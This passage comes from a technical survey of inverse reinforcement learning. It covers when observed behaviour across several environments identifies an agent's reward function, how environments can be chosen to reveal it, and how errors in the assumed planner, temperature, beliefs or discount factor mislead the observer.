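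The 2024 theorems require every policy to spend at least a minimum share of its time in every state, while Hao and colleagues require the source data to cover the states that matter in the target environment. The 2026 proof also needs neither of these coverage conditions, though the reward can still be estimated only in directions that affect the expert's behaviour.

Villin and colleagues extended the fast rate to several environments. They add up the curvature from all the demonstrations, so a direction remains unknown only if it has no curvature in any observed environment. The loss in a new environment depends on how that environment's curvature compares with the total. The loss can be large if behaviour there is sensitive to a direction about which the demonstrations give little information.

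This comparison considers all the environments together, so it can give a guarantee even when every pair shares more than the constants. It also reflects how informative the agent's actual behaviour is, which the angles ignore. But it depends on the unknown true reward, so the observer can estimate it reliably only after collecting a fair amount of data. The proof's guarantee begins only once the accumulated curvature reaches a threshold that grows with the fourth power of the number of steps in a demonstration.

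## How much is lost when the environments are given, not chosen?

Observers usually can't choose the environments in which they see the agent. An experimenter who could build any environment and watch the agent in it would learn faster, and this difference in speed is what other observers lose. Amin and Singh worked out how quickly such an experimenter can find the reward function of a strictly optimal agent, assuming that the reward depends only on the state.

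### An experimenter who can build anything

The method is a binary search. The experimenter first looks for the states with the highest and lowest rewards. To do this, the experimenter groups the states into pairs and gives the agent two actions, one that stays put and one that leads to the other state in the pair. The agent's choice shows which of the two states has the higher reward. One environment can hold all the pairs, so each environment halves the number of candidates for the best state. With 100 states, seven environments are enough to find the best one, and another seven are enough to find the worst.

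The experimenter then measures the reward of every other state by offering gambles between the best and worst states. Once the agent enters the best or worst state, it can never leave. In each other state, it can stay for good or take a gamble that leads to the best state with probability p and to the worst otherwise. If the worst reward counts as 0 and the best as 1, the gamble yields p per step on average. The current state's reward is therefore at least p if the agent stays and at most p if it gambles. Since p can differ from state to state, each new environment halves the remaining range of possible rewards for every state at once.

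Suppose, as in the earlier maze, that square x has the highest reward, the worst square has none, and square y has a tenth of x's reward. The agent gambles when p is 50%, 25% or 12.5%, and stays when p is 6.25%. After two more environments, the experimenter knows that y's reward is between 9.4% and 10.9% of x's. Comparing distances in mazes could only narrow the range to between 8.6% and 10.7%, but varying p can narrow it indefinitely.

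Six rounds of gambles determine every reward to within 1% of the full range, so 20 environments are enough for 100 states. In general, the number needed grows like log(d/ε), where d is the number of states and ε the permitted error, and doubling the number of states adds two environments.

If the experimenter can also add known rewards, a single well-designed environment is enough. In Amin and colleagues' version, each state has one action that keeps the agent there and another that takes it to a reference state with a reward of 0. The experimenter adds a known bonus to each state and adjusts it from task to task until the agent is nearly indifferent between the two actions. If all the rewards lie between −1 and 1, seven tasks determine them to within 0.01, however many states there are.

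### Choosing from a restricted set

Amin and Singh think it is unrealistic to expect anyone to rearrange an agent's world so freely. An experimenter can put up walls in a maze, but can't make a single step carry the agent from a bottom corner to a top corner. They therefore also consider an observer who must choose from a fixed set of environments.

The greedy algorithm chooses environments to shrink the polytope of reward functions that fit the behaviour seen so far. For each available environment, it considers every way the agent might behave there and finds the smallest volume of reward functions that the observation could rule out. It then picks the environment with the largest guaranteed volume.

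If the best possible strategy can guarantee to rule out a volume V of reward functions with n environments, the greedy algorithm comes within ε of V after n ln(V/ε) environments. An environment never rules out more reward functions later than it would have earlier, because other observations may already have removed some of them. Some available environment therefore always closes at least 1/n of the remaining gap between V and the volume ruled out so far.

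They tested the algorithm on the kind of 10-by-10 maze described earlier, where behaviour from a single maze left an error above 5 on the worst square. For comparison, two other observers drew mazes at random, one using a distribution in which some rows and columns had many more walls than others. After 25 mazes, the better of these two had an average error of 0.97. The greedy observer had an error of 0.27, and had already reached 0.97 after 16 mazes.

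An error of 0.97 is almost as large as the smaller rewards of 1, so an observer could still miss one of them entirely. The random observers also seemed to stop improving. Amin and Singh suggest that these observers may have already learned all they could from the kinds of maze they usually drew. The greedy observer chose from just ten random mazes each time, so even a little choice helped a lot.

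These errors also depend on how each observer picks one reward function from those that remain. They all used an extended version of Ng and Russell's rule, which favours rewards that are mostly zero. The true rewards were mostly zero too, so the errors might well be larger for an agent with nonzero rewards on many squares.

### Tasks set by an opponent

The environments an observer comes across may not vary as much as random mazes do. At the other extreme, an opponent sets each task after seeing how the learner has done so far. Amin and colleagues study this case for the learner described earlier, which proposes a policy for each task and sees a person's demonstration only if the policy's average discounted reward per step is more than ε below that of the best policy. They count each such shortfall as a mistake.

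The opponent can easily stop the learner from identifying the reward, for example by setting the same task every time. But then the learner makes at most one mistake, because it can copy the demonstration from then on. To cause more mistakes, the opponent has to set tasks that reveal something new. Amin and colleagues use this to prove that a learner can keep the total number of mistakes below

2d(d + 1) log(4√d/ε)

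for rewards between −1 and 1. Here d is the number of states minus one, or the number of features if the reward is a weighted sum of known features.

The learner treats the d unknown rewards as a point in d-dimensional space. It keeps an ellipsoid (a stretched ball) that is sure to contain this point, and proposes the best policy for the reward function at the centre. When it makes a mistake, the person demonstrates a policy that is better than the learner's by more than ε under the true reward. The person's policy can't be better under the reward at the centre, because the learner's policy is optimal for that reward. The true reward must therefore lie on a known side of a flat cut through the centre. The learner discards the other side and finds the smallest ellipsoid that contains the rest.

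The new ellipsoid is only a little smaller than the old one, because it extends into the discarded half. With ten states, each mistake is guaranteed to shrink the volume by only about 5%. Since each mistake loses more than ε of reward, no cut can remove a reward function that is within ε/2 of the true one in every state. The volume therefore can't fall below a minimum, and the bound on mistakes is the number of 5% cuts needed to reach it. For ten states and ε = 0.01, the bound is about 1,300 mistakes.

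Amin and colleagues also prove that an opponent who chooses the tasks can force any learner to make on the order of d log(1/ε) mistakes. The opponent tests one state at a time. In each task, the right choice depends on whether that state's hidden reward is above or below a threshold, which the opponent sets at the middle of the range still possible. The learner can only guess, so it is wrong half the time, and each task halves the range for that state only. With ten states and ε = 0.01, this gives roughly 30 mistakes. An experimenter who designs the tasks runs the same search on every state at once and needs seven demonstrations.

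In practice, a person is more likely to demonstrate a path than a full policy. A path from the usual starting point might never pass through the state where the learner went wrong, so Amin and colleagues have the person start from that state. A single path is also noisy evidence of the policy, so the learner waits for a batch of mistakes and makes one cut based on their average. The bound then grows to the order of d²/ε², ignoring logarithmic factors.

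### Acting well without knowing the reward

Optimisation researchers study nearly the same problem under the name inverse optimisation, which means inferring an objective from observed choices. *Online Inverse Linear Optimization* (2025) describes it as one of the foundations of IRL. *Optimal and Efficient Online Inverse Optimization* (Gupta, Guruganesh and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a trainee doctor who recommends a treatment for each patient and then sees which one a senior doctor picks. The senior doctor always weighs the same d attributes in the same way but never explains the weights. In IRL, a policy can take the place of the treatment, with the time it spends in each state as its attributes.

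These researchers add up the learner's shortfalls instead of counting its mistakes. Sakaue (2026), in *Tight Regret Bound for Online Inverse Linear Optimization via Multiscale Matrix Weights*, proved that a learner can keep the expected total below a constant multiple of √d, however many rounds there are and whatever choices they offer. No learner can do better than order √d. Sakaue's constant is about two million, and no practical limit on the method's running time is known. A month later, Gupta and colleagues published a fast method that keeps the total below 13√d. With nine attributes (d = 9), the total stays below 39, and a single bad recommendation can add as much as 2 to it.

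Their method also lowers the limit on mistakes when there are many states. Each mistake in the setting of Amin and colleagues gives exactly the kind of cut that the method uses, so we can derive a limit of about 13d/ε from its guarantee. With 1,000 states and ε = 0.1, this is about 130,000 mistakes, compared with 14 million for the ellipsoid method. With ten states and ε = 0.01, the ellipsoid method's limit is much lower.

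None of this requires the learner to find out what the person wants. Gupta and colleagues' method never rules out any set of weights. It moves its estimate towards weights that would explain the latest choice, taking shorter steps in directions it has recently explored. Sakaue also points out that poor recommendations can continue indefinitely even when the total loss is bounded, if the losses they cause become small enough.

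### When given tasks do identify the reward

Amin and colleagues give one condition under which a learner has identified the reward even though someone else set the tasks. If the learner can no longer make a mistake on any possible task, its estimate is within ε of the true reward in every state.

To see why, suppose the estimate for some state is off by more than ε. Suppose also that the learner's task is to either spend its time in that state or stay in the reference state, and that the known task reward cancels the learner's estimate. The learner is then indifferent and may choose wrongly. The wrong choice loses as much reward as the estimate is off, which is more than ε, so a mistake was still possible.

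The condition covers every task that anyone could set, so a long run without mistakes isn't enough to satisfy it. A learner might work for years without a mistake in offices where the lights run on a timer, and still not know whether to press the switch in an office that has one. To find out, it would have to be given the right tasks, and it can't arrange that if someone else sets them.

### Several environments, chosen or not

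In practice, an observer may be able to choose from a modest number of environments. *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis, 2024) gives a method for choosing among them. The observer keeps a probability distribution over reward functions. For each environment, the observer finds the policy that does best on average under this distribution and calculates how far it is expected to fall short of the optimal policy for the true reward. The agent then demonstrates in the environment with the largest expected shortfall. If the expected shortfall is zero in every available environment, the average reward function already gives an optimal policy in each of them.

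They tested an approximate version on a continuous maze and three simulated robots, varying the walls, the gravity and the robots' bodies. Each method saw 50 demonstrations and then had to produce policies for ten new environments per task. On a scale where 0 is a random policy and 100 is the expert, the average test scores were:

| Demonstrations from | Maze | Hopper | HalfCheetah | Swimmer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
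| Chosen environments | 71 | 52 | 35 | 69 |
| Random environments | 53 | 56 | 40 | 53 |
| One environment | 52 | 34 | 16 | 44 |

The mean score over the four tasks rose from 37 with one environment to 51 with random ones and 57 with chosen ones. About two thirds of the improvement came from having several environments, whether or not they were chosen. With only five or ten runs per task, some of the differences between chosen and random environments could be due to chance. For the swimmer, a simple copy of the expert's policy scored 130, so there was no need to infer a reward.

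Villin and colleagues choose environments by how much each would reveal about an entropy-regularised agent, measured by the curvature described earlier. Their rule compares each environment's curvature with the total collected so far and picks the environment that would add the most.

After an initial phase in which the observer visits every environment in turn, the loss shrinks at a guaranteed rate that doesn't depend on how many environments are available. An observer who keeps cycling through them has a weaker guarantee. If only one environment in a hundred is informative, that observer sees it only once in every hundred demonstrations.

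Villin and colleagues compared several methods on the sets of ten environments described earlier. Besides the "uniformly diverse" sets, where every pair was about equally far apart, they used uneven sets, where some environments were close together and others isolated. The table gives the worst loss over 1,000 unseen environments after 100 demonstrations, in hundredths and averaged over 20 runs:

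| Method | Uniformly diverse set | Uneven set |
|---|---|---|
| Active choice from the start | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Active choice after an initial phase | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| Kleine Buening and colleagues' rule | 3.32 | 16.52 |
| All ten in turn | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| One environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| Copied policy from one environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |

An observer who can't choose the environments loses little if they are evenly spread, but a lot if most of them repeat each other. In the uniformly diverse sets, taking the ten environments in turn gave 98% of the improvement that active choice made over a single environment. In the uneven sets it gave only 41%, and the result was barely better than copying the agent's policy from one environment. Active choice in the uneven sets concentrated on the environments most like the others and on the most isolated one.

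Every method had higher losses in the uneven sets than in the uniformly diverse ones, which the angles between pairs would not predict. The second principal angle averaged 33 degrees in the uneven sets and only about 2 degrees in the uniformly diverse ones. This seems to be another sign that pairwise angles can be a poor guide to what ten environments reveal together.

The initial phase is necessary for the proof, but leaving it out gave better results. Villin and colleagues also tried choosing the whole sequence of environments before seeing any demonstration, using the information each environment would give about an agent with no rewards. In the uneven sets, the best version had a loss of 12.64, almost the same as with active choice. But in a set of random mazes, a sequence chosen in advance did worse than taking the mazes in turn.

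### Mazes without a solution

Those mazes were 7-by-7 grids with three rewarded squares. Of the 100 mazes in a set, about a third had walls that cut the agent off from all three. Active choice reached the same loss after 20 demonstrations as taking the mazes in turn did after 100. It often picked mazes without a solution.

In an open maze with no reachable goals, an entropy-regularised agent picks all its actions equally often. Villin and colleagues point out that this shows that the reward is the same on every square the agent can reach. The observer can then rule out many reward functions that include small rewards or penalties on those squares. Kleine Buening and colleagues had written that observers learn nothing from unsolvable mazes, and counted it as an advantage of their rule that it generally avoids them. They are right about a strictly optimal agent, which may do anything when it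 has nothing to gain.

### What no choice can supply

Choosing environments well reduces the number of demonstrations an observer needs, but it can't reveal a part of the reward that doesn't affect behaviour in any available environment. Villin and colleagues' bound on the loss in a new environment includes a term for this part. The term depends on how strongly this part of the reward affects behaviour in the new environment. Collecting more demonstrations, or collecting them in a different order, doesn't change it.

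For any change in the reward that would affect behaviour somewhere, an experimenter who can build any environment can build one that reveals it. When the environments are given, adding one of a new kind can reveal more about the reward than any number of well-chosen demonstrations from the existing ones.

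## What if the model of the agent is wrong?

The results so far assume that the observer knows the rule the agent uses to turn rewards into behaviour, that the agent knows how its environment works, and that its reward function never changes. These assumptions are unlikely to be exactly true of a person. Some errors in them do little harm, and others make the agent's behaviour in two environments seem contradictory. The worst lead the observer to a wrong reward function that fits everything the observer has seen.

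### Planners and rewards

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what an observer can learn without assuming any rule for how the agent turns its reward function into behaviour. They call this rule a planner, a function that takes a reward function and returns a policy. The planner includes all the agent's skill and biases. The observer sees only the policy and has to split it into a planner and a reward function.

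Without further assumptions, every reward function is possible, because some planner returns the observed policy whatever reward it is given. Three simple splits fit any policy:

- a planner that always returns the observed policy, with a reward of 0 everywhere
- a planner that takes the action with the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for the actions the agent takes and 0 for all others
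- a planner that takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, with the negative of that reward function

Every split also has an opposite that fits the behaviour equally well. If an agent does as well as it can under a reward function r, its behaviour also fits an agent that does as badly as it can under −r. The can-collecting robot may be rewarded for collecting cans and be good at it, or rewarded for avoiding them and be bad at it.

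A preference for simplicity does not reliably rule out such explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that describes the planner and the reward. Any pair that fits contains enough information to compute the policy, and turning a policy into one of the three simple splits takes only a little more code. These splits are therefore never much longer than the shortest explanation, and the mirror image adds little more than two minus signs. A realistic account of a person is probably longer, because it has to include details such as how much an irrelevant number changes what the person will pay for chocolate, and how much for wine. This is a conjecture, but the mirror image is a problem even if it is false.

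Armstrong and Mindermann write that observing the agent in many environments may not remove this ambiguity. But their theorem covers only a single environment, because their planner takes only a reward function as input. We can extend the theorem by letting the planner take the environment as input too.

With several environments, a planner that looks only at immediate rewards is ruled out as soon as the agent's policy differs between them, because with a fixed reward function it would act the same in all of them. A planner that ignores the reward it is given can still fit the behaviour, because it could contain the agent's real planner and reward function and run them in each environment. This takes hardly more code than the true explanation. A planner that minimises reward also fits when paired with −r, since minimising −r is the same as maximising r in every environment.

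An observer who only wants to predict the agent can ignore the mirror image, because it gives the same predictions in every environment. But someone who tried to help the agent by maximising −r would be working against the agent.

A known reward can rule out the mirror image. If the robot receives a bonus for waiting and then waits more often, the mirror image is wrong, because it implies that the robot would wait less often. The observer must still assume that the robot values the bonus. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative, and argue that people must share some of them, since people often agree about what others want.

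### Which errors are tolerable?

Skalse and Abate ask how far the rule an agent follows can differ from the particular rule the observer assumes. By their stricter standard, the difference is tolerable if the inferred reward function always ranks policies in the observed environment as the true one does. By their weaker standard, the two reward functions need only have the same optimal policies.

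If the observer assumes a strictly optimal agent, no error meets either standard, except in a trivial environment with one state and two actions. If the observer assumes an entropy-regularised agent, the only error that meets the stricter standard is a wrong temperature. The same is true if the observer assumes an agent that calculates long-run values without an entropy bonus and then chooses with the exponential formula. For this last kind of agent, Skalse and Abate also show that an error meets the weaker standard exactly when the agent's actual rule takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often.

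An entropy-regularised agent doesn't always choose the best action most often. At a temperature of 2, the can-collecting robot with a low charge waits 42% of the time and recharges 34% of the time, although recharging earns more in the long run. It has three actions to choose from on a low charge and only two on a high one, so the entropy bonus gives it a reason to stay on a low charge. An observer who assumed the rule without the bonus would conclude that waiting was the best action.

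Errors about the environment are worse. Skalse and Abate prove that any error in the transition law or discount factor, however small, can put the inferred reward function at least half the maximum distance from the true one. They also prove that a slightly wrong estimate of the policy can lead to almost the opposite reward function. For example, in environment A, the agent chooses "move" on 50.02% of its visits to state 0 if the reward in state 1 is 0.001, and on 49.98% if it is −0.001. Skalse and Abate point out that their proof of this second result uses only rewards close to zero, so an observer could avoid the problem by assuming a minimum size for the agent's rewards.

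These are worst cases for a single environment. The proofs about the transition law and the discount factor rely on reward functions that produce the same behaviour in one environment but differ greatly when judged in another. A second environment can rule out many of these, so the theorems don't directly apply to several environments. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour note that their guarantees for several environments still hold if the agent is only nearly optimal, with an extra error term. Their geometric argument implies that a small angle between the environments would magnify this error too, and that more demonstrations would not reduce it.

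### An unknown temperature

The temperature λ only multiplies the right-hand side of the linear system for the two value functions. If λ is the same in both environments, an observer who doesn't know it therefore loses only the scale of the reward, as with one environment. The observer doesn't need that scale to predict the same agent's behaviour at the same temperature.

If the temperature changes between environments, the error can be much worse. Suppose the agent has a temperature of 1 in environment A but 0.5 in environment B, where "move" works only half the time. The probability that it picks the action leading towards state 1 is then 71% in A and 84% in B. An observer who assumes a temperature of 1 in both finds that exactly one reward function fits, up to a constant. This reward function, with 9 for moving from state 0 to state 1 and −9 for moving back, is the same one that the false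 anchor on "stay" produced earlier. It gives the same wrong predictions when both actions are disabled.

### A test that needs two environments

If the reward can be any function of state and action, behaviour in a single environment can't contradict the observer's assumptions, because the theorem of Cao and colleagues gives a reward function for every policy that takes all actions with positive probability. With two environments, the observer can use the surplus equations in the linear system to test those assumptions. The system has |A||S| equations and rank at most 2|S| − 1, so the two policies must satisfy at least |A||S| − 2|S| + 1 restrictions. For environments A and B, this minimum is 4 − 3 = 1.

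To find this restriction, take the log odds of "move" against "stay" in one state and multiply by λ. The result is the immediate reward for moving rather than staying, plus the discounted gain from being more likely to end up in the other state. Now add the results for the two states. What the agent gains by moving from state 0 to state 1, it loses by moving back, and these terms cancel because "move" is equally reliable in both states. Only the immediate rewards are left, and they are the same in A and B. The restriction is therefore:

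log odds of "move" in state 0 + log odds of "move" in state 1 = the same number in both environments

The original agent has a temperature of 1 in both environments. Its log odds are 0.90 and −0.90 in A, and 0.82 and −0.82 in B. They sum to zero in each environment, so the test detects no error.

Suppose the agent wrongly believes that in B "move" always works from state 0, but knows it is unreliable from state 1. Its log odds in B are then 1.05 and −0.52, which add up to 0.52, and no reward function fits both policies. With about 280 visits to each state in each environment, this discrepancy would be twice its standard error.

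Larger environments give more restrictions. A 10-by-10 grid with four actions gives at least 400 − 199 = 201 restrictions. A pair of environments that reveals less about the reward is also a stricter test, because a lower rank means more restrictions. For environments C and D, which have the same shaping space, the rank is 2 and there are two restrictions, so the agent's policy in C completely determines what its policy in D should be.

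A failed test doesn't show which assumption is wrong. The reward or the temperature may have changed between environments, the transition law may be wrong, or the agent may be mistaken about its environment. The reward may also depend on the next state, or on something missing from the observer's list of states. A wrong value for a shared temperature can't be the cause, since rescaling the right-hand side doesn't affect whether the system has a solution.

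When there are few restrictions, passing the test is weak evidence that the model of the agent is right. The agent whose temperature halved in B passes, because its log odds still add up to zero in each environment. Observing it with both actions disabled would reveal the error.

### Mistaken beliefs

Suppose the agent hasn't noticed that "move" is unreliable in B. It behaves exactly as it does in A, so the right-hand side of the linear system is zero. The two environments pass the rank test, so only constant value functions solve the system. The inferred reward is then λ times the logarithm of the policy, up to a constant.

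The same thing happens whenever an agent behaves identically in two environments that pass the rank test. An observer who assumes the agent's beliefs are correct will infer that it values the actions themselves, and so will mistake a habit for a preference. This observer would expect the agent to keep its old policy however the environment changed, which would be right only until the agent noticed the change.

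Some economists treat beliefs as one more unknown. *Identification of Rational Inattention-Additive Random Utility Models* (2026) is about people who decide how much effort to spend learning about their options before choosing. An observer can recover one part of their payoff and the cost of attention from their choices, even if their beliefs are wrong and the observer doesn't know them. The observer can recover only certain features of another part of the payoff without some knowledge of those beliefs. If the observer knows all the payoffs and the cost of attention, they can recover the beliefs too. The model has separate observed variables that affect each part of the payoff and the cost of attention, which a record of behaviour in a few environments may not provide.

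A bias that the observer knows about can even help to identify the reward function. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), two rewards lie near a hole. A rational person moves away from the hole whichever reward is larger, so the observer can't tell which one is. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger reward, which shows the observer which one it is.

### Learning the bias along with the reward

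In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tried to learn the planner from data on many gridworlds, which had different reward functions but the same planner. They point out that negating the rewards and reversing the planner would still fit the data, so they needed a further assumption. In one method, they assumed that the observer knew the rewards in some of the gridworlds. In the other, they assumed that the demonstrator was close to optimal, and started from a neural network trained to imitate an optimal planner.

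They simulated twelve kinds of demonstrator on 14-by-14 grids with seven rewarded squares. Some planned only a few steps ahead, some gave in to nearby temptations, and some misjudged how often their moves would fail. Half of them also chose their actions with random noise. Each method received 8,000 policies. For the method with known rewards, 7,000 of these came with their reward functions. The table shows how much of the maximum true reward a planner could collect by using the inferred rewards, averaged over all the demonstrators:

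| Method | Share of maximum reward |
|---|---|
| Assume a strictly optimal demonstrator | 67% |
| Assume a noisily optimal demonstrator | 80% |
| Learn the planner, with some rewards known | 90% |
| Learn the planner, starting near optimal | 86% |
| Learn the planner from a random start | 3% |

All these methods used a neural network as the planner, which is only approximate. For an optimal demonstrator, exact planning gave 98%, compared with 87% for the method with known rewards. Shah and colleagues conclude that the loss from approximate planning outweighs the benefit of learning the bias. Their averages are more favourable to learning, since the exact planner scored only 72% over all twelve demonstrators and did very badly with some of the noisy ones.

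The results from the random start illustrate the ambiguity between planner and reward in practice. Shah and colleagues also moved the walls, kept the rewards the same, and tested how well each method predicted the demonstrator's actions. For an optimal demonstrator, the method with a random start predicted 72% of actions correctly, compared with 64% for the one that started near optimal, even though the rewards inferred from the random start were almost useless for planning.

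Shah and colleagues call it a strong assumption that the planner stays the same across tasks. People may plan the same way for variations of one task, but they probably rely on different shortcuts for different tasks.

### Inferring how patient the agent is

Economists have worked on a narrower problem, in which the agent's decision rule is known except for its discount factor. In a single environment, every discount factor fits the agent's behaviour when paired with some reward function. Abbring and Daljord (2018), in *Identifying the Discount Factor in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, narrow the range of discount factors by assuming that some action earns the same immediate reward in two states with different prospects. This assumption is called an exclusion restriction.

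One of their examples is Medicare drug insurance in the United States. In the data they describe, patients paid 25% of their drug costs while their total for the year was between $275 and $2,510, and then the full cost up to $5,726. A prescription is presumably worth the same to a patient at $1,000 as at $2,400. But late in the year, a patient at $2,400 who thinks ahead will cut back before reaching $2,510, while one who doesn't will cut back only afterwards. The two spending levels serve as two environments with the same reward.

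Abbring and Daljord also set the reward of one reference action to zero. Each exclusion restriction then gives an equation in which the discount factor is the only unknown. The equation can have more than one solution, because a patient agent with little at stake later may respond in the same way as an impatient agent with a lot at stake. In an example with three states and two actions, discount factors of 0.34 and 0.95 both fit. Further restrictions can decide between such solutions or show that no discount factor fits. The survey *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization* (2021) notes that applied studies usually make other assumptions too, such as a specific formula for the payoffs.

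People may also give extra weight to the present. *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (Abbring, Daljord and Iskhakov, 2025) uses a model in which the agent discounts each step by δ and multiplies all later rewards by a further factor β. With two exclusion restrictions, usually only a finite number of pairs (β, δ) fit the agent's choices. The proof assumes that the agent correctly foresees its own future bias. In simulations, the product βδ could be estimated precisely but β and δ separately could not, because they affect the choices in almost the same way.

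Abbring and colleagues suggest looking for preference reversals instead. Many people would take one apple today over two tomorrow, but two apples in a year and a day over one in a year. No constant discount factor can explain both choices. To see such a reversal, the observer needs to vary when the rewards arrive, and most changes to a transition law don't vary the timing alone.

### Rewards that differ between tasks

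If the reward can be completely different in each environment, watching the agent in a second environment does not help identify its reward in the first. The observer then has two separate problems, each with as many free dimensions as there are states.

An undetected change in the reward has the same effect as an undetected change in temperature. If the agent receives 1 per step in state 1 of environment A and 2 in state 1 of environment B, it behaves in B as if the reward were still 1 and its temperature had halved. An observer who assumes a constant reward again infers a reward of 9 for moving to state 1 and −9 for moving back.

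The observer can allow for a limited change in the reward between environments by using restrictions that would otherwise test the model. Suppose the reward for moving from either state is lower in B than in A by an unknown amount w. At a temperature of 1, the sum of the two log odds is then lower in B by 2w. The observer can calculate w and still recover the rest of the reward up to a constant, but has no restriction left to test the model. An unknown change in the reward for being in state 1 doesn't affect the sum, so the observer can't detect or measure it from A and B.

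Multi-task IRL deals with many tasks or agents whose rewards may differ. Some earlier methods sort the demonstrators into a few groups that each share a reward function. *Scalable Multi-Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Tran, Wan and colleagues, 2026) instead gives each agent its own. It describes commuters who differ in how much they care about speed, cost and crowding, and a planner who wants to predict how each will travel once a train line closes.

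Their method assumes that the commuters' log odds for different actions are mixtures of a few shared patterns. It can then use data from commuters who have used a certain station to estimate the choices of a commuter who never has. The assumption concerns choice probabilities, so researchers can test it against data. Recovering the rewards also takes less computing, because the most computationally demanding step is needed once per pattern rather than once per agent. With 128 agents, the method was up to 13 times as fast as one that handled them one at a time.

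Pooling the agents doesn't remove the basic ambiguity, since each agent's reward could still include its own shaping term. Tran and colleagues remove it with a normalisation, assuming that in each state every agent's average reward over a known distribution of actions equals a known number. This generalises the economists' anchor and has the same weakness, because we can't tell from behaviour in the original environment that the assumption is false. We could tell by observing the commuters after the closure. If each commuter's reward had stayed the same, the rank condition would apply to each of them separately.

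### Evidence from real agents

Rolland et al., Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, Shah et al., and Tran et al. all tested their methods on simulated agents, which let them compare the inferred reward with the true one. But they also chose the agents' decision rules, so the results can't show how well those rules describe people or animals.

The field studies that Abbring and Daljord discuss do involve real people. Besides the Medicare patients, they describe drivers who buy petrol more often as they get closer to earning a loyalty reward. Both groups' behaviour suggests that people look ahead. But each study compares behaviour across states of one environment, and nobody knows the true rewards, so the studies don't test whether a reward inferred in some environments predicts behaviour in another.

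Other evidence on people also casts doubt on the assumptions. Abbring and Daljord cite a review which found that estimated discount factors vary substantially between populations and between kinds of choice. An observer may therefore be wrong to assume that a person has the same discount factor at work and at home. The review also found that data often contradict constant discounting. According to Rolland and colleagues, empirical and experimental work in economics often rejects simple reward functions. Skalse and Abate cite a study that found observable differences between human demonstrations and data generated from the standard models.

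People's own accounts of what they want are not a fixed standard either. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which people's assessments of their own values changed with the order of the questions. From the answers alone, an observer can't tell whether the reward changed or whether it stayed the same and the planner is sensitive to question order.
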